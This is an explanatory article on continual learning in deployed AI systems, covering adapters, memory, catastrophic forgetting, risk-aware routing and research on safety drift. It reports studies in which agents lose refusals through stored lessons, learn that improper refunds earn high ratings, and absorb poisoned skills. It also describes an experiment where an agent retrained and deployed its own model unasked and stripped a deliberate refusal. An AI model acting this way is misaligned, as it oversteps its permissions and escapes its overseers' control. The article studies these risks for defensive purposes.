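# Safe continual learning in deployed AI models: routing, memory, failure diagnosis and rollback

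## What does it mean for a deployed model to keep learning?

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep acquiring knowledge and skills from experience while retaining the useful ones it already has. The term originally referred to the laboratory problem of training a neural network on one task after another. It now also covers commercial systems that change while people use them, such as a chatbot that stores facts about a customer, a coding assistant that writes notes for its next session, or a model that its developer retrains on recent conversations. These changes can make a system more useful, but they can also make it behave differently from the version that passed its safety tests.

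### Train, freeze, test, release

Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. The network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training starts from random weights. An algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The finished weights contain what the model has learned.

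Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further by the same procedure on a smaller, narrower set of chosen material, so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or handles the jargon of a trade. After that they freeze the weights, test the result and release it. Transformer's explainer *Teaching AI to learn* notes that, because the weights are frozen, a user who praises an answer in a chat does not change them.

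Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model is expensive, and a firm that wants ten specialised versions has to store ten full copies. To avoid this, a developer can leave the base model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights beside it, called an adapter, which staff can later attach or remove. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the adapter multiplies two thin tables, B and A, and adds the product to a table of the model's weights, W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 32 needs about 262,000, or one sixty-fourth as many.

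The other way to change what a model does is to change the text it reads, which requires no training and leaves the weights the same. For each request, the model reads the text in its context window, which can hold the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the software has fetched. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro had a context window of about 2 million tokens (word fragments), which Transformer equates to 25 novels.

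### Three levels of learning after release

Testing before release makes sense if everybody gets the system that was tested. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue that this condition is failing and that evaluators should study how a system's behaviour changes over time. They sort continual learning into three levels by what carries the learning.

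In-context learning lasts for one session. When a user corrects the model, the correction stays in the context window, and the model uses it in later answers until the session ends.

In storage-based learning, the system saves information outside its weights and can retrieve it in a later session, while the weights stay as they were at release. Chatbot memory features work this way, as do the files of reusable instructions that coding agents keep. (An agent is a system built to take actions with tools as well as produce text.)

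Parameter-based learning changes a system's parameters, usually its weights, in response to experience after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues also count changes to how the system's parts connect. They exclude one-off fine-tuning by a customer and the release of a new version, because neither is a continuous, automatic response to experience.

By their account, the first two levels are in wide use and weight changes after release are still under research. At least one commercial product is an exception, or near-exception. The software firm Cursor retrains its coding model Composer on live use, as *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts the weights, runs tests and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. Because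 Composer can change several times a day in response to recent use, it is closer to a system that learns in use than to one that is upgraded annually, although one could count each update as a new version release and so exclude it.

An agent can learn a good deal through storage alone. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory learned from verdicts and corrections it received in its ordinary work. With Mistral Large, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as a baseline that looked things up in a fixed store. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the channels directly in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, using one model of 9 billion parameters on 109 tasks in four environments. Copying transcripts of earlier attempts into the context raised the success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Also training a LoRA adapter on the same attempts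 raised it to 51.6%. They call the transcript method in-context learning, but it belongs with storage in the scheme above because the transcripts carry over from task to task. The adapter's extra two points are a small gain from a single small model. Its effect on the agent's behaviour is probably more interesting. With transcripts alone, the agent often skipped inspecting and checking the task in front of it. Reinforcement learning on the adapter, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, partly restored those checks.

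Storage-based learning is widely used but far from reliable. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave agents with frozen weights 120 professional tasks of five levels each, where later levels build on earlier work. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores depend on both how well an agent does the work and how well it learns from it, so they are only a rough measure of learning.

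### A notation for the changing system

The exam's designers write learning as an operator that takes the model's parameters, whatever the system has stored outside them, and some experience, and returns new parameters and a new store. Questions about control need a finer division of the store. Let the state of the system after t updates be

Sₜ = (θₜ, Aₜ, Rₜ, Mₜ, Iₜ)

where θ stands for the weights of the main network, A for the adapters, R for the router (the component that decides which model, adapter, memory or person handles a request), M for the memory and I for the standing instructions. At release θ₀ is the base model, and in many designs θ never changes afterwards. An update operator U maps the state and a batch of experience e to a new state:

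Sₜ₊₁ = U(Sₜ, eₜ)

The experience can include requests, answers, the results of actions and people's reactions. The system draws its answer y to a request x from a probability distribution p(y | Sₜ, x), where x includes everything in the current session. A frozen system has Sₜ = S₀ at all times, so the same request always gives the same distribution.

In-context learning changes x but not S, so it is not an update in this sense. Storage-based learning changes M, or I if the system may rewrite its own instructions. Parameter-based learning changes θ, A or R. Drift is the difference between two states' answers to the same requests, and it is natural to measure it from the anchor version, the last one that went through full testing. One test cannot cover every user of a system with personal memories, because each user has a different M and therefore a different state.

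### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing a model's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities it learned earlier. This problem is much older than language models. It occurs because the same weights in a neural network store many pieces of knowledge, so an adjustment that fits a new example disturbs what the network learned before. If the training data contain only new examples, nothing in training corrects this.

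Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested a neural network in 1989 with an exercise from research on human memory, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) describe in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. The learner studies a list of word pairs such as locomotive–dishtowel and table–street, then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as locomotive–banana and table–basket. Learning the second list wrecked the network's recall of the first.

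Networks of this type learn much better when old and new material are mixed and each step is small. McClelland and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network learned facts about trees, flowers, birds and fish over 500 passes through the data. By pass 200 it had separated plants from animals, and by pass 500 it had separated the finer groups as well. In a follow-up to the original experiment, a network that received only the fact that a sparrow is a bird, mixed in with the older facts, could then answer other questions about sparrows. However, this method is slow and needs the old data, and developers of a deployed model often lack either the time or the data. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the classical problem as keeping the total error across all k tasks low after learning the kth, when the data for the first k − 1 are gone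 or only partly available.

Large language models can also lose existing abilities when they are trained on new tasks. According to Hou and colleagues, researchers who fine-tuned models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on a series of tasks found losses in domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, with larger losses in the larger models. Tests with TRACE, a benchmark for this kind of sequential training, also showed damage to instruction following and to safety alignment, which includes the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. An update meant to teach a model about invoices can therefore make it less likely to refuse such requests. Part of the measured loss is recoverable, because the knowledge is still in the weights and the model has only stopped applying it to the task.

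Changing less of a model reduces forgetting, but it can also limit what the model learns. This is known as the trade-off between stability, the retention of what a network already knows, and plasticity, its capacity to learn something new. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning all the weights of BERT-Base, a small older language model, produced average forgetting of 19.9%, against 0.6% with LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model still ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, presumably because the LoRA model had learned each task less well to begin with. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, saw the same pattern with a method that changes only a few stored rows per step. It gained 2.5 points on medical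 exam questions and barely affected anything else, while LoRA and full fine-tuning gained more but caused more drift elsewhere.

Training with an adapter can still cause a model to forget. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), a model trained on official clinical guidelines with LoRA, a common adapter method, lost 7.7 points on unrelated tests, compared with 4.7 under full fine-tuning, and it learned the guidelines less well. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) also found severe forgetting with both methods after a model had learned 1,000 facts one by one. The one dependable advantage of an adapter is that staff can detach it and recover the exact base model.

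### Fast and slow learning

Animals face the same trade-off, and a theory of how brains handle it gave AI researchers the idea of learning at two speeds. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) illustrates the trade-off with an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. The animal has to learn from that one encounter to avoid the place. But a large, sudden change to a network that stores general knowledge about animals could damage the knowledge it stores about harmless ones.

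McClelland and colleagues proposed that mammals have two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores particular experiences quickly and keeps them fairly separate. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays recent memories to the neocortex, mixed with others, and each replay changes the neocortex a little. This transfer is called consolidation. The theory explains why, in amnesia, damage to the hippocampus destroys recent memories and spares old ones. In two experiments on rats, damage within a day of an experience reduced later performance to chance, whereas damage after a longer delay did much less harm. The theory is not universally accepted, and its proponents have revised it. In the 2016 version, the neocortex can absorb new information quickly when it fits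 what is already there.

An AI system can store a lesson quickly in the memory M, then consolidate it into the weights θ and A, which change more slowly. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen et al., 2026) tested a related design that alternated between improving a set of written prompts, the fast part, and training the weights. At the same level of reward, the trained model ended up much closer to the base model than under reinforcement learning alone, with up to 70% lower KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. It also stayed able to learn a new task. When a model trained on mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning was then trained on a fact-checking task, its accuracy fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there, while the two-speed version did nearly as well as a fresh model. These training runs used tasks with automatic or rubric-based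 scores, whereas a deployed system gets less clear signals, such as whether a customer seemed pleased.

### An invented example: the support assistant

Suppose a software firm runs a support assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day. Each night, the firm automatically updates the assistant using that day's conversations.

| Part of the state | In the assistant | What the nightly update may change |
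|---|---|---|
| θ, main network | A language model from an outside supplier | Nothing |
| A, adapters | One per product | The weights of any adapter |
| R, router | Picks the adapter for the product in question | How it sorts unclear requests |
| M, memory | Notes shared by all products | Adds and rewrites notes |
| I, instructions | Company policy, including the refund rule | Nothing; only staff edit it |

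Policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. A supervisor approves a refund on day 45 for a customer who lost work in an outage, and the assistant stores a note that refunds settle complaints about outages. All products share one memory, so the note soon appears in conversations about products that had no outage. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in coding agents, where a repair rule learned from one kind of bug can enter the prompts for another kind through a shared memory. Customers who get refunds give high ratings, and the nightly update trains the adapters towards highly rated conversations. After a month, with 30 updates and about 300,000 requests, the assistant routinely grants refunds that policy forbids. The refund rule in its instructions is unchanged, and no single night's change was large enough to alarm anyone.

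Routing could send refund requests to a person or to a component that does not learn from them, and could confine a lesson about one product to that product. A readable memory would let staff find the note about outages, see which conversation it came from and correct it. Diagnosis would detect that refunds outside policy had risen since the anchor version and trace the rise to the note and the adapters trained on its results. Rollback would restore those adapters and notes to a state recorded before the problem began, ideally without discarding everything else the assistant learned that month.

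## What can go wrong when a model learns in use?

The support assistant had passed its tests and nobody attacked it, yet after a month it was breaking the refund policy. The worry behind this example has a general form. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, sets it out for systems whose weights change. Extended to memory, the argument runs:

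1. A safety test gives evidence about the version of the system that evaluators had in front of them.
2. Learning in use replaces that version with later ones.
3. Learning can alter safe behaviour, either because safety training lies in the same weights that later training adjusts or because stored memories can outweigh it.
4. A test result from before release therefore becomes weaker evidence as the system learns.

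### Do test results expire?

The first premise holds for a frozen system, because users get the version that the evaluators tested. For a learning system, evaluators could fill the memory with invented records and test it before release, but they would have to guess what months of real use will leave there, including lessons that led to other lessons. They could also test later versions as they appear, but Oxford AIGI points out that if the system learns from the tests too, it may learn to pass them rather than to be safe. Many methods for aligning a model also assume a single base model that doesn't change, according to the abstract of the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*.

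Cursor's Composer learns from users' reactions, but in most products the part that changes is the memory. Oxford AIGI acknowledges that continual learning at scale has not reached the most advanced models, and its examples are hypothetical. In one, a coding assistant refuses a request and the user objects that the work is legitimate, which is usually true. After thousands of such exchanges, the assistant refuses less often, even when it should refuse.

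A common reply to the whole argument is that small updates leave most test results valid, particularly if people can read them. The first half of this reply can be made exact. Let u(S) be the share of unsafe answers that version S gives on some fixed mix of requests. Let d(S, S′) be the total variation distance between two versions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any set of answers, averaged over the same requests. Then

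u(Sₜ) ≤ u(S₀) + d(S₀, Sₜ)

and

d(S₀, Sₜ) ≤ d(S₀, S₁) + d(S₁, S₂) + … + d(Sₜ₋₁, Sₜ)

If the anchor version S₀ gave unsafe answers to 1% of requests and the system has drifted by at most 2 percentage points since, the rate is now at most 3%. Keeping the system close to the anchor therefore limits how often it gives unsafe answers. But a limit on each night's change gives little protection by itself, because 30 nightly updates of 1 point each can add up to 30 points.

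Averaging drift over all requests can also hide a large change on rare ones. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a system could go from refusing all dangerous requests to refusing none while d rose by only 0.001. Operators would have to measure drift on dangerous requests separately to see the change.

A small change to a model's weights can cause a large change in its behaviour. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment at MIT in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit was meant to have a large effect, so it is weak evidence about ordinary updates, but it shows that an update can't be judged safe by how few weights it changes.

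An advantage of readable updates is that staff can delete a harmful document from a store, whereas Oxford AIGI notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. However, someone who reads a note may not be able to predict how it will change the system's behaviour. This matters for the memory experiments below, in which the notes were both readable and harmless.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

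Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a safe model more willing to help with harmful requests. More recent evidence comes from models that produce their own training data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied "misevolution", in which a self-improving system changes in harmful, unintended ways. One of their subjects was Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results.

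The researchers tested Absolute-Zero models of 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after this training, along with a 70-billion-parameter model that had learned from planning tasks it created itself. All of them became less safe. In a separate run of 200 training steps, with a safety test every ten steps, safety declined gradually. The researchers found that this decline occurred even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

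The change was starker in SEAgent, a system that operates a computer and picks its training tasks based on its recent failures. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. After training, in the cases Shao and colleagues describe, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

These results support the claim that safety and skill share the same weights. Training rewarded the models for solving problems and gave them no practice in refusing, so nothing protected their refusals from the catastrophic forgetting that affects other abilities. A short round of safety training after the self-training raised one 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. However, these were research systems, and their developers had not mixed safety examples into the self-training, which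 a commercial developer could do.

Training a model on users' approval is risky because it rewards whatever pleases them. OpenAI found this in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also damage behaviour unrelated to the training material. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on insecure code, and the models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment. Researchers have since found other kinds of narrow training that cause it, but they do not yet understand well why the misbehaviour spreads as it does.

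A firm whose system learns in use therefore has to test each update on more than the subject it was meant to teach. A coding assistant that learned from flawed code might still write passable code but give worse medical advice.

It is less clear that ordinary use would supply the trigger. Shao and colleagues stress that their self-training data came from the system's normal operation, whereas Betley and colleagues deliberately chose insecure examples. A developer who prepares a fine-tuning set can look for such examples and remove them. The developer has much less chance to do that when a system trains on whatever its users accept, and users do accept insecure code. It is an open question whether they accept enough of it to cause broad misbehaviour.

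### Harmless memories can outweigh safety training

An agent with frozen weights can also become less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven models. The agents first did harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and stored short lessons from them. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, each with the three most relevant lessons from memory, and counted how often the agents carried out the tasks.

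When the researchers filled the memory in advance, every model's success rate on harmful tasks rose, by 6 to 14 percentage points on the browser benchmark BrowserART, by 2 to 7 on a second web benchmark, and by 3 to 12 on household tasks. Longer prompts can also confuse a model, so the researchers ran a control in which they removed the lessons and padded the standing instructions to the same length. The table gives the BrowserART results for the five models in this control, using a memory that kept growing during use instead of the prefilled one.

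| Model | Harmful tasks carried out, before learning | With lessons from memory | With padding instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Padding made little difference, so the content of the lessons must account for most of the rise. The lessons told the agent how to complete tasks and gave it no examples of stopping. Zhao and colleagues read through the cases that had changed from safe to unsafe. In some, the lesson was fine in general but dangerous in the new setting, such as how to light something in a house. In others, it was a plain routine, such as opening a container and putting an object in it. In a smaller group, the lesson had only fixed the format of the agent's output, so the agent could finish a harmful task it would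 previously have failed. The split between these types is rough because there were few cases. The percentages for Claude-4.5-Sonnet on BrowserART are consistent with 4, 6 and 1 out of 11.

Agents showed more unsafe behaviour when their prompts contained more lessons. Unsafe behaviour rose early, and no model returned to its starting level, even in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests.

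The form in which a system stores a lesson also affects safety. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared records of an agent's harmless actions with reusable instructions distilled from those records. With a Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters, the instructions led to more unsafe actions than the records on all three benchmarks. This is a problem for designers, because instructions are shorter than records and easier for staff to read. A plausible reason for the result is that a record describes what happened once, while an instruction is meant to guide what the agent does next time. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, focuses on this kind of change, in which an observation can become an instruction and then a standing rule. Information that was legitimate in its first role may be unsafe in a later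 one.

Shao and colleagues found the largest fall in refusals through memory alone. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and saved the strategies it had used. Before the repairs, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests where it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It did neither for the remaining requests, about a quarter of the total. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, refusals rose only to 66.9%.

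They also tested an agent similar to the support assistant, giving it a memory and a simulated customer service job. It behaved well for 50 rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Its safety score then collapsed. The score was based on ten test requests and one simulated job, so the exact timing is unreliable. But the drop was sudden, unlike the slow decline under self-training, and a monthly test could easily miss it.

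In a broader test, the researchers wrote 40 histories from sales, service, medicine and finance in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. With these histories in memory, models including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro took the shortcut, against the interests of the user or the firm, in more than 60% of cases. They never did so without the histories. The test measures how readily a model picks up a bad lesson. Because the researchers wrote the histories, it does not show how often such lessons would come up in real work.

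In most of these experiments, a fair amount of the original test result still held after the model had learned in use. Claude-4.5-Sonnet still turned down or failed at more than three quarters of the harmful browser tasks, and it remained the safest of the models in the table. The coding agent's refusals were the exception, and an operator who relied on the 99.4% figure would have been badly wrong. Nobody could have told from reading the memories which outcome to expect.

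### Unsafe steps inside useful skills

Agents can learn harmful behavior from real experience. They read web pages, open files and take requests from strangers. Some of these strangers may plant false lessons on purpose, an attack known as memory poisoning. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how one bad experience can turn into a lasting habit in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up an automatic step that sends a project's local settings files to a team server, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone else asks for the standard setup on a new copy of the project. The agent follows its saved procedure and sends private files to an outside address, although nothing in the new request asked for this.

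The harm recurs only if the agent writes the unsafe step into a skill, retrieves that skill for a later task, and follows it. Mao and colleagues built a test that records each of these events separately. Each of its 25 episodes has 21 tasks. The agent first gets nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones in alternating blocks, adding to its skill library as it goes. The researchers then wipe everything except the library and give the agent three more harmless tasks.

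Researchers tested 21 combinations of agent software and learning method. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21, and in 15 the harm carried over into the final harmless tasks. Learning made the agents better at harmless work in 15 combinations and more likely to complete malicious tasks in 17. A firm that chose its learning method by how much useful work the agents did would have missed the problem.

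Mao and colleagues conclude that the risk comes from skill learning itself. That is a strong claim, given that all four agent programs ran on the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, and nearly half the tasks in each episode were malicious, far more than most deployed agents would meet. The harm does look preventable. A filter that checked skills both when the agent wrote them and when it retrieved them cut harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0% on one of the agent programs. The filter could delete unsafe passages or narrow a rule, but not add text. It sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed, but a version that took more care to keep those steps still cut harm by 16 percentage points.

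Agents can also save software tools, and they reuse them carelessly. Shao and colleagues gave eight models pairs of similar tasks, where a tool from the first could be dangerous in the second. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. This figure measures carelessness rather than drift, because it doesn't compare the same agent before and after a period of learning.

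The order of a system's steps can also go wrong. The same researchers used an automatic method to optimise a coding system for its score on programming problems. The resulting design generates three answers and chooses among them, and a reviewer would have found no dangerous content in it. Yet refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and complete harmful code is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

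### The agent that retrained its own model

In all these experiments, the researchers had set up the learning. Irregular, an AI security company, wanted to know whether an agent would start a weight update on its own. Its *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a system in which separate copies of one open-weights model powered a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. (Open weights are weights that anyone can download, run and alter.) The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had made up. The model had never seen kelp, and the application scored 0% on a set of test queries.

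The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle the queries. They did not mention training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights and training software, and it could deploy a new model. It traced the wrong answers to the model it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model and deployed the new version. This changed the application and every later copy of the agent.

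Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application itself offered a clear fix. More capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. They were less reliable at completing the whole update.

Retraining unintentionally stored secrets in the model's weights. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that Irregular had planted six made-up secrets in the agent's training material, including an access key, an email address and a home address. The updated model could reproduce those three without access to the source. A secret that had been in one file was therefore available to every service that used the model.

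In another test, Irregular first trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent fine-tuned the model again, which removed the refusal. The model itself would not write the necessary training examples, so the agent wrote a program that produced them. A deliberate restriction and a fault presumably looked the same to the agent, because users complained about both.

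Irregular concludes that permission to train a model should be separate from permission to put a new version into service. Each can be a legitimate engineering task, but an agent that can do both can make a lasting change that nobody approved. A firm would decide beforehand whether a job may change the model at all, and someone other than the agent would test and approve the result before users got it. In the support assistant's case, the nightly job could prepare new adapters but not install them.

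Irregular built its system so that retraining was possible and tempting, and the experiment does not measure how often agents do this in ordinary companies. Models' ability to do it is also still unreliable. In the preprint behind The Rio Times's headline, Fan, Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and invited it to edit them directly. Of eight sessions under their second protocol, three ended in a submitted edit, and the best of these raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The researchers still ask that a person approve every model made this way.

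### Could an agent's values change?

The failures described so far are measured changes in behaviour. In 2026, AI safety researchers made a more speculative argument that learning in use could change an agent's values, meaning the goals and standards it applies across many situations. They propose three ways this might happen.

An agent that learns after release could pick up bad conduct from its job, because some jobs reward it. A developer can drop training exercises that reward cheating before release, but a deployed agent learns from the work it is given. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and people who sell for a living often get better at manipulation. Wang and colleagues (2026) arguably gave an agent such a job when they trained it to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding the obvious signs of AI writing. The refund experiment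 shows that an agent can learn a bad rule from feedback, but it is conjecture that many such rules would become general values.

Values might also change through reflection. An agent planning how to reach a goal has to ask whether each intermediate step is worth taking, and it might also ask whether the goal itself is worth pursuing. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls it value systematisation when an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person who starts from everyday morality and ends up a utilitarian has gone through something similar. An agent with memory can carry such conclusions into later sessions. The argument for this route rests on reasoning and on the comparison with people. Its proponents say that several other researchers disagree with them about whether agents will reflect on their goals, and that some of the resulting changes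 might be for the better.

The last route is shared memory. If many copies of an agent read and write the same store, a goal that one copy adopts can reach the rest. Coding agents on the same project already share a file of notes, and Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that spread by persuading users to post text that brings out the same persona in other chats. Alex Mallen argues that the goals most likely to spread this way are those that involve gaining long-term influence, since an agent with such a goal has a reason to pass it on. None of the experiments above shows an agent passing on such a goal.

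The proponents think the danger is much greater when updates are unbounded and nobody can read them. Storing what a model learns as text has its own risk, because an agent can copy a file of notes more easily than a set of weights. The proponents are cautiously hopeful that better training of a model's character before release will make its values hard to change, and that companies could repeat some of that training alongside each update. They think companies are fairly unlikely to offer the public an agent with unbounded, unreadable updates, at least while safer designs can do most office work. Companies might instead keep such agents in-house for difficult research and give customers tested snapshots, but the proponents are unsure how likely this is.

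## Which component should handle a request, and what may it learn from it?

The support assistant's router only picks an adapter, and all the adapters share the same notes. A router can also decide which stored state a request may read and which it may change. For a request x, it would return

R(x) = (c, r, w)

where c is the component that answers, r is the part of the memory it may read, and w is the part that the request may change. Reading and changing need separate permissions, because a request can make good use of old lessons and still be a bad source of new ones. The firm might set them like this:

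| Request | Who answers (c) | May read (r) | May change (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I export my files? | Small model with the product's adapter | That product's notes | That product's notes |
| A question about two products | Large model | Both products' notes | Nothing |
| A refund on day 10 | Large model | Refund policy and notes that staff have reviewed | Nothing |
| A refund on day 45 | A supervisor | The customer's full history | Only what the supervisor writes |

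Some methods also route inside the network during training, so that a lesson changes only certain weights, but R acts on whole requests.

### Learned routers and cascades

Most work on routing concerns c, usually with the aim of saving money. A learned router predicts how well each available model would answer a request without running any of them. To build one, a developer collects requests, runs every model on them, scores the answers, and trains a small predictor to estimate those scores from the text of the request. For each new request, the router subtracts something for price from each model's estimated score and picks the model with the highest result. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) lists several kinds of predictor. The simplest finds the most similar past requests and looks up which model did best on them. These routers treat each request separately, which is a weakness when a conversation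 gradually becomes serious.

A cascade decides whether to use a stronger model after the cheapest one has answered. A checker scores the answer, and the system passes the request on if the score is too low. Suppose the small model costs 1 cent per request, the large one costs 10 cents, and 30% of requests go on to the large model. The average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents. A router that sent the same 30% straight to the large model would average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 cents. The cascade costs slightly more and is slower on hard requests, but its decision is based on an actual answer instead of the request alone.

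Two early routing systems were FrugalGPT (2023) and RouteLLM (2024). According to *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), FrugalGPT showed that combining different models can improve the balance of cost and quality. RouteLLM was trained on people's preferences between answers to decide when to use the stronger of two models. Developers have since applied routing to safety checks too. SafeRoute, as described in *MultiTurnRoute*, sends only the hard inputs to the larger of two safety filters.

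### When some mistakes cost more than others

A router trained on average quality treats a clumsy sentence and an unauthorised payment as one error each. Abbas and colleagues argue that it should also weigh the consequences of being wrong. Their measure, risk-adjusted deployment efficiency or RADE, starts from the expected cost of a request:

C = C_infer + C_retry + C_review + Σₖ pₖLₖ

The first three terms are the costs of running the model, of retries and of human review. For each type of failure k, pₖ is its probability and Lₖ the damage it does. The operator then picks the system with the highest

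U − λC, subject to pₖ ≤ εₖ for every critical type of failure

where U is the value of the work done correctly, λ converts cost into the same units, and εₖ is the highest probability the operator will tolerate. When two paths deliver the same value, this means choosing the one with the lower running cost plus expected loss, provided it stays within the limits.

An expensive model can be the better choice in this comparison. In the invented figures below, a wrong answer costs the firm and the customer a combined $40, and a human review costs $2.

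| Cost per request | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 1 cent | 10 cents |
| Retries | 20% × 1 cent = 0.2 cents | 5% × 10 cents = 0.5 cents |
| Human review | 5% × $2 = 10 cents | 2% × $2 = 4 cents |
| Damage from wrong answers | 1% × $40 = 40 cents | 0.2% × $40 = 8 cents |
| Total | 51.2 cents | 22.5 cents |

Some failures, such as a severe medical error or the exposure of sensitive personal data, have no defensible price. RADE leaves these out of the sum and only caps their probability, so savings elsewhere can't offset them. Abbas and colleagues also explain why they subtract cost from value instead of dividing value by cost. Suppose each success is worth $1, and one system completes 20% of requests at 1 cent each while another completes 90% at 10 cents each. Division gives the first system a score of 20 and the second a score of 9, even though the first fails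 four times out of five. Subtraction ranks the second higher, with a net value of 80 cents per request against 19 cents for the first.

Because an operator has an interest in setting low losses and loose limits, Abbas and colleagues want outsiders to help set them. They also want the limits to hold for each affected group as well as on average. The paper reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence that routers built this way cause fewer serious failures.

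Any such router depends on recognising which requests are high-stakes. Suppose that 200 of the support assistant's 10,000 daily requests are high-stakes and the router catches 95% of them. It sends the other 10 to the weak path. If that path fails on 20% of them, there are two high-stakes failures a day, or about 60 a month, not counting failures on the strong path. To reduce that to one a month, the router would have to catch about 99.9% of high-stakes requests. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a router that sent every request to the weak path would still sort 98% of them correctly.

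The missed requests matter more in a system that learns. If the weak path is allowed to write to memory, a mistaken refund can be stored as a lesson. This is a good reason to let requests change stored state only after a second check.

The 95% is also likely to drop for unfamiliar requests. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested routers that chose among up to 44 models, using 393 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When the test categories were absent from the router's training, in 82% to 91% of cases the router sent every request to the model that had caused the least harm in training. An operator could have chosen that model without a router. The average reduction in harm was 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the number of models, and the median was zero. The router did much better when the test requests came from familiar categories. This is a company preprint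 on benchmark prompts, but operators most need a safety router for unfamiliar requests.

### When the system should not answer alone

A router can also decline to choose a model. Let u(x) be a score of how uncertain or risky a request is. The system answers only when u(x) is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of requests it answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those requests. If errors fall from 4% to 1% when coverage drops from 100% to 80%, the score separates hard requests from easy ones. If errors stay at 4%, the system is refusing a fifth of requests without becoming more accurate on the rest.

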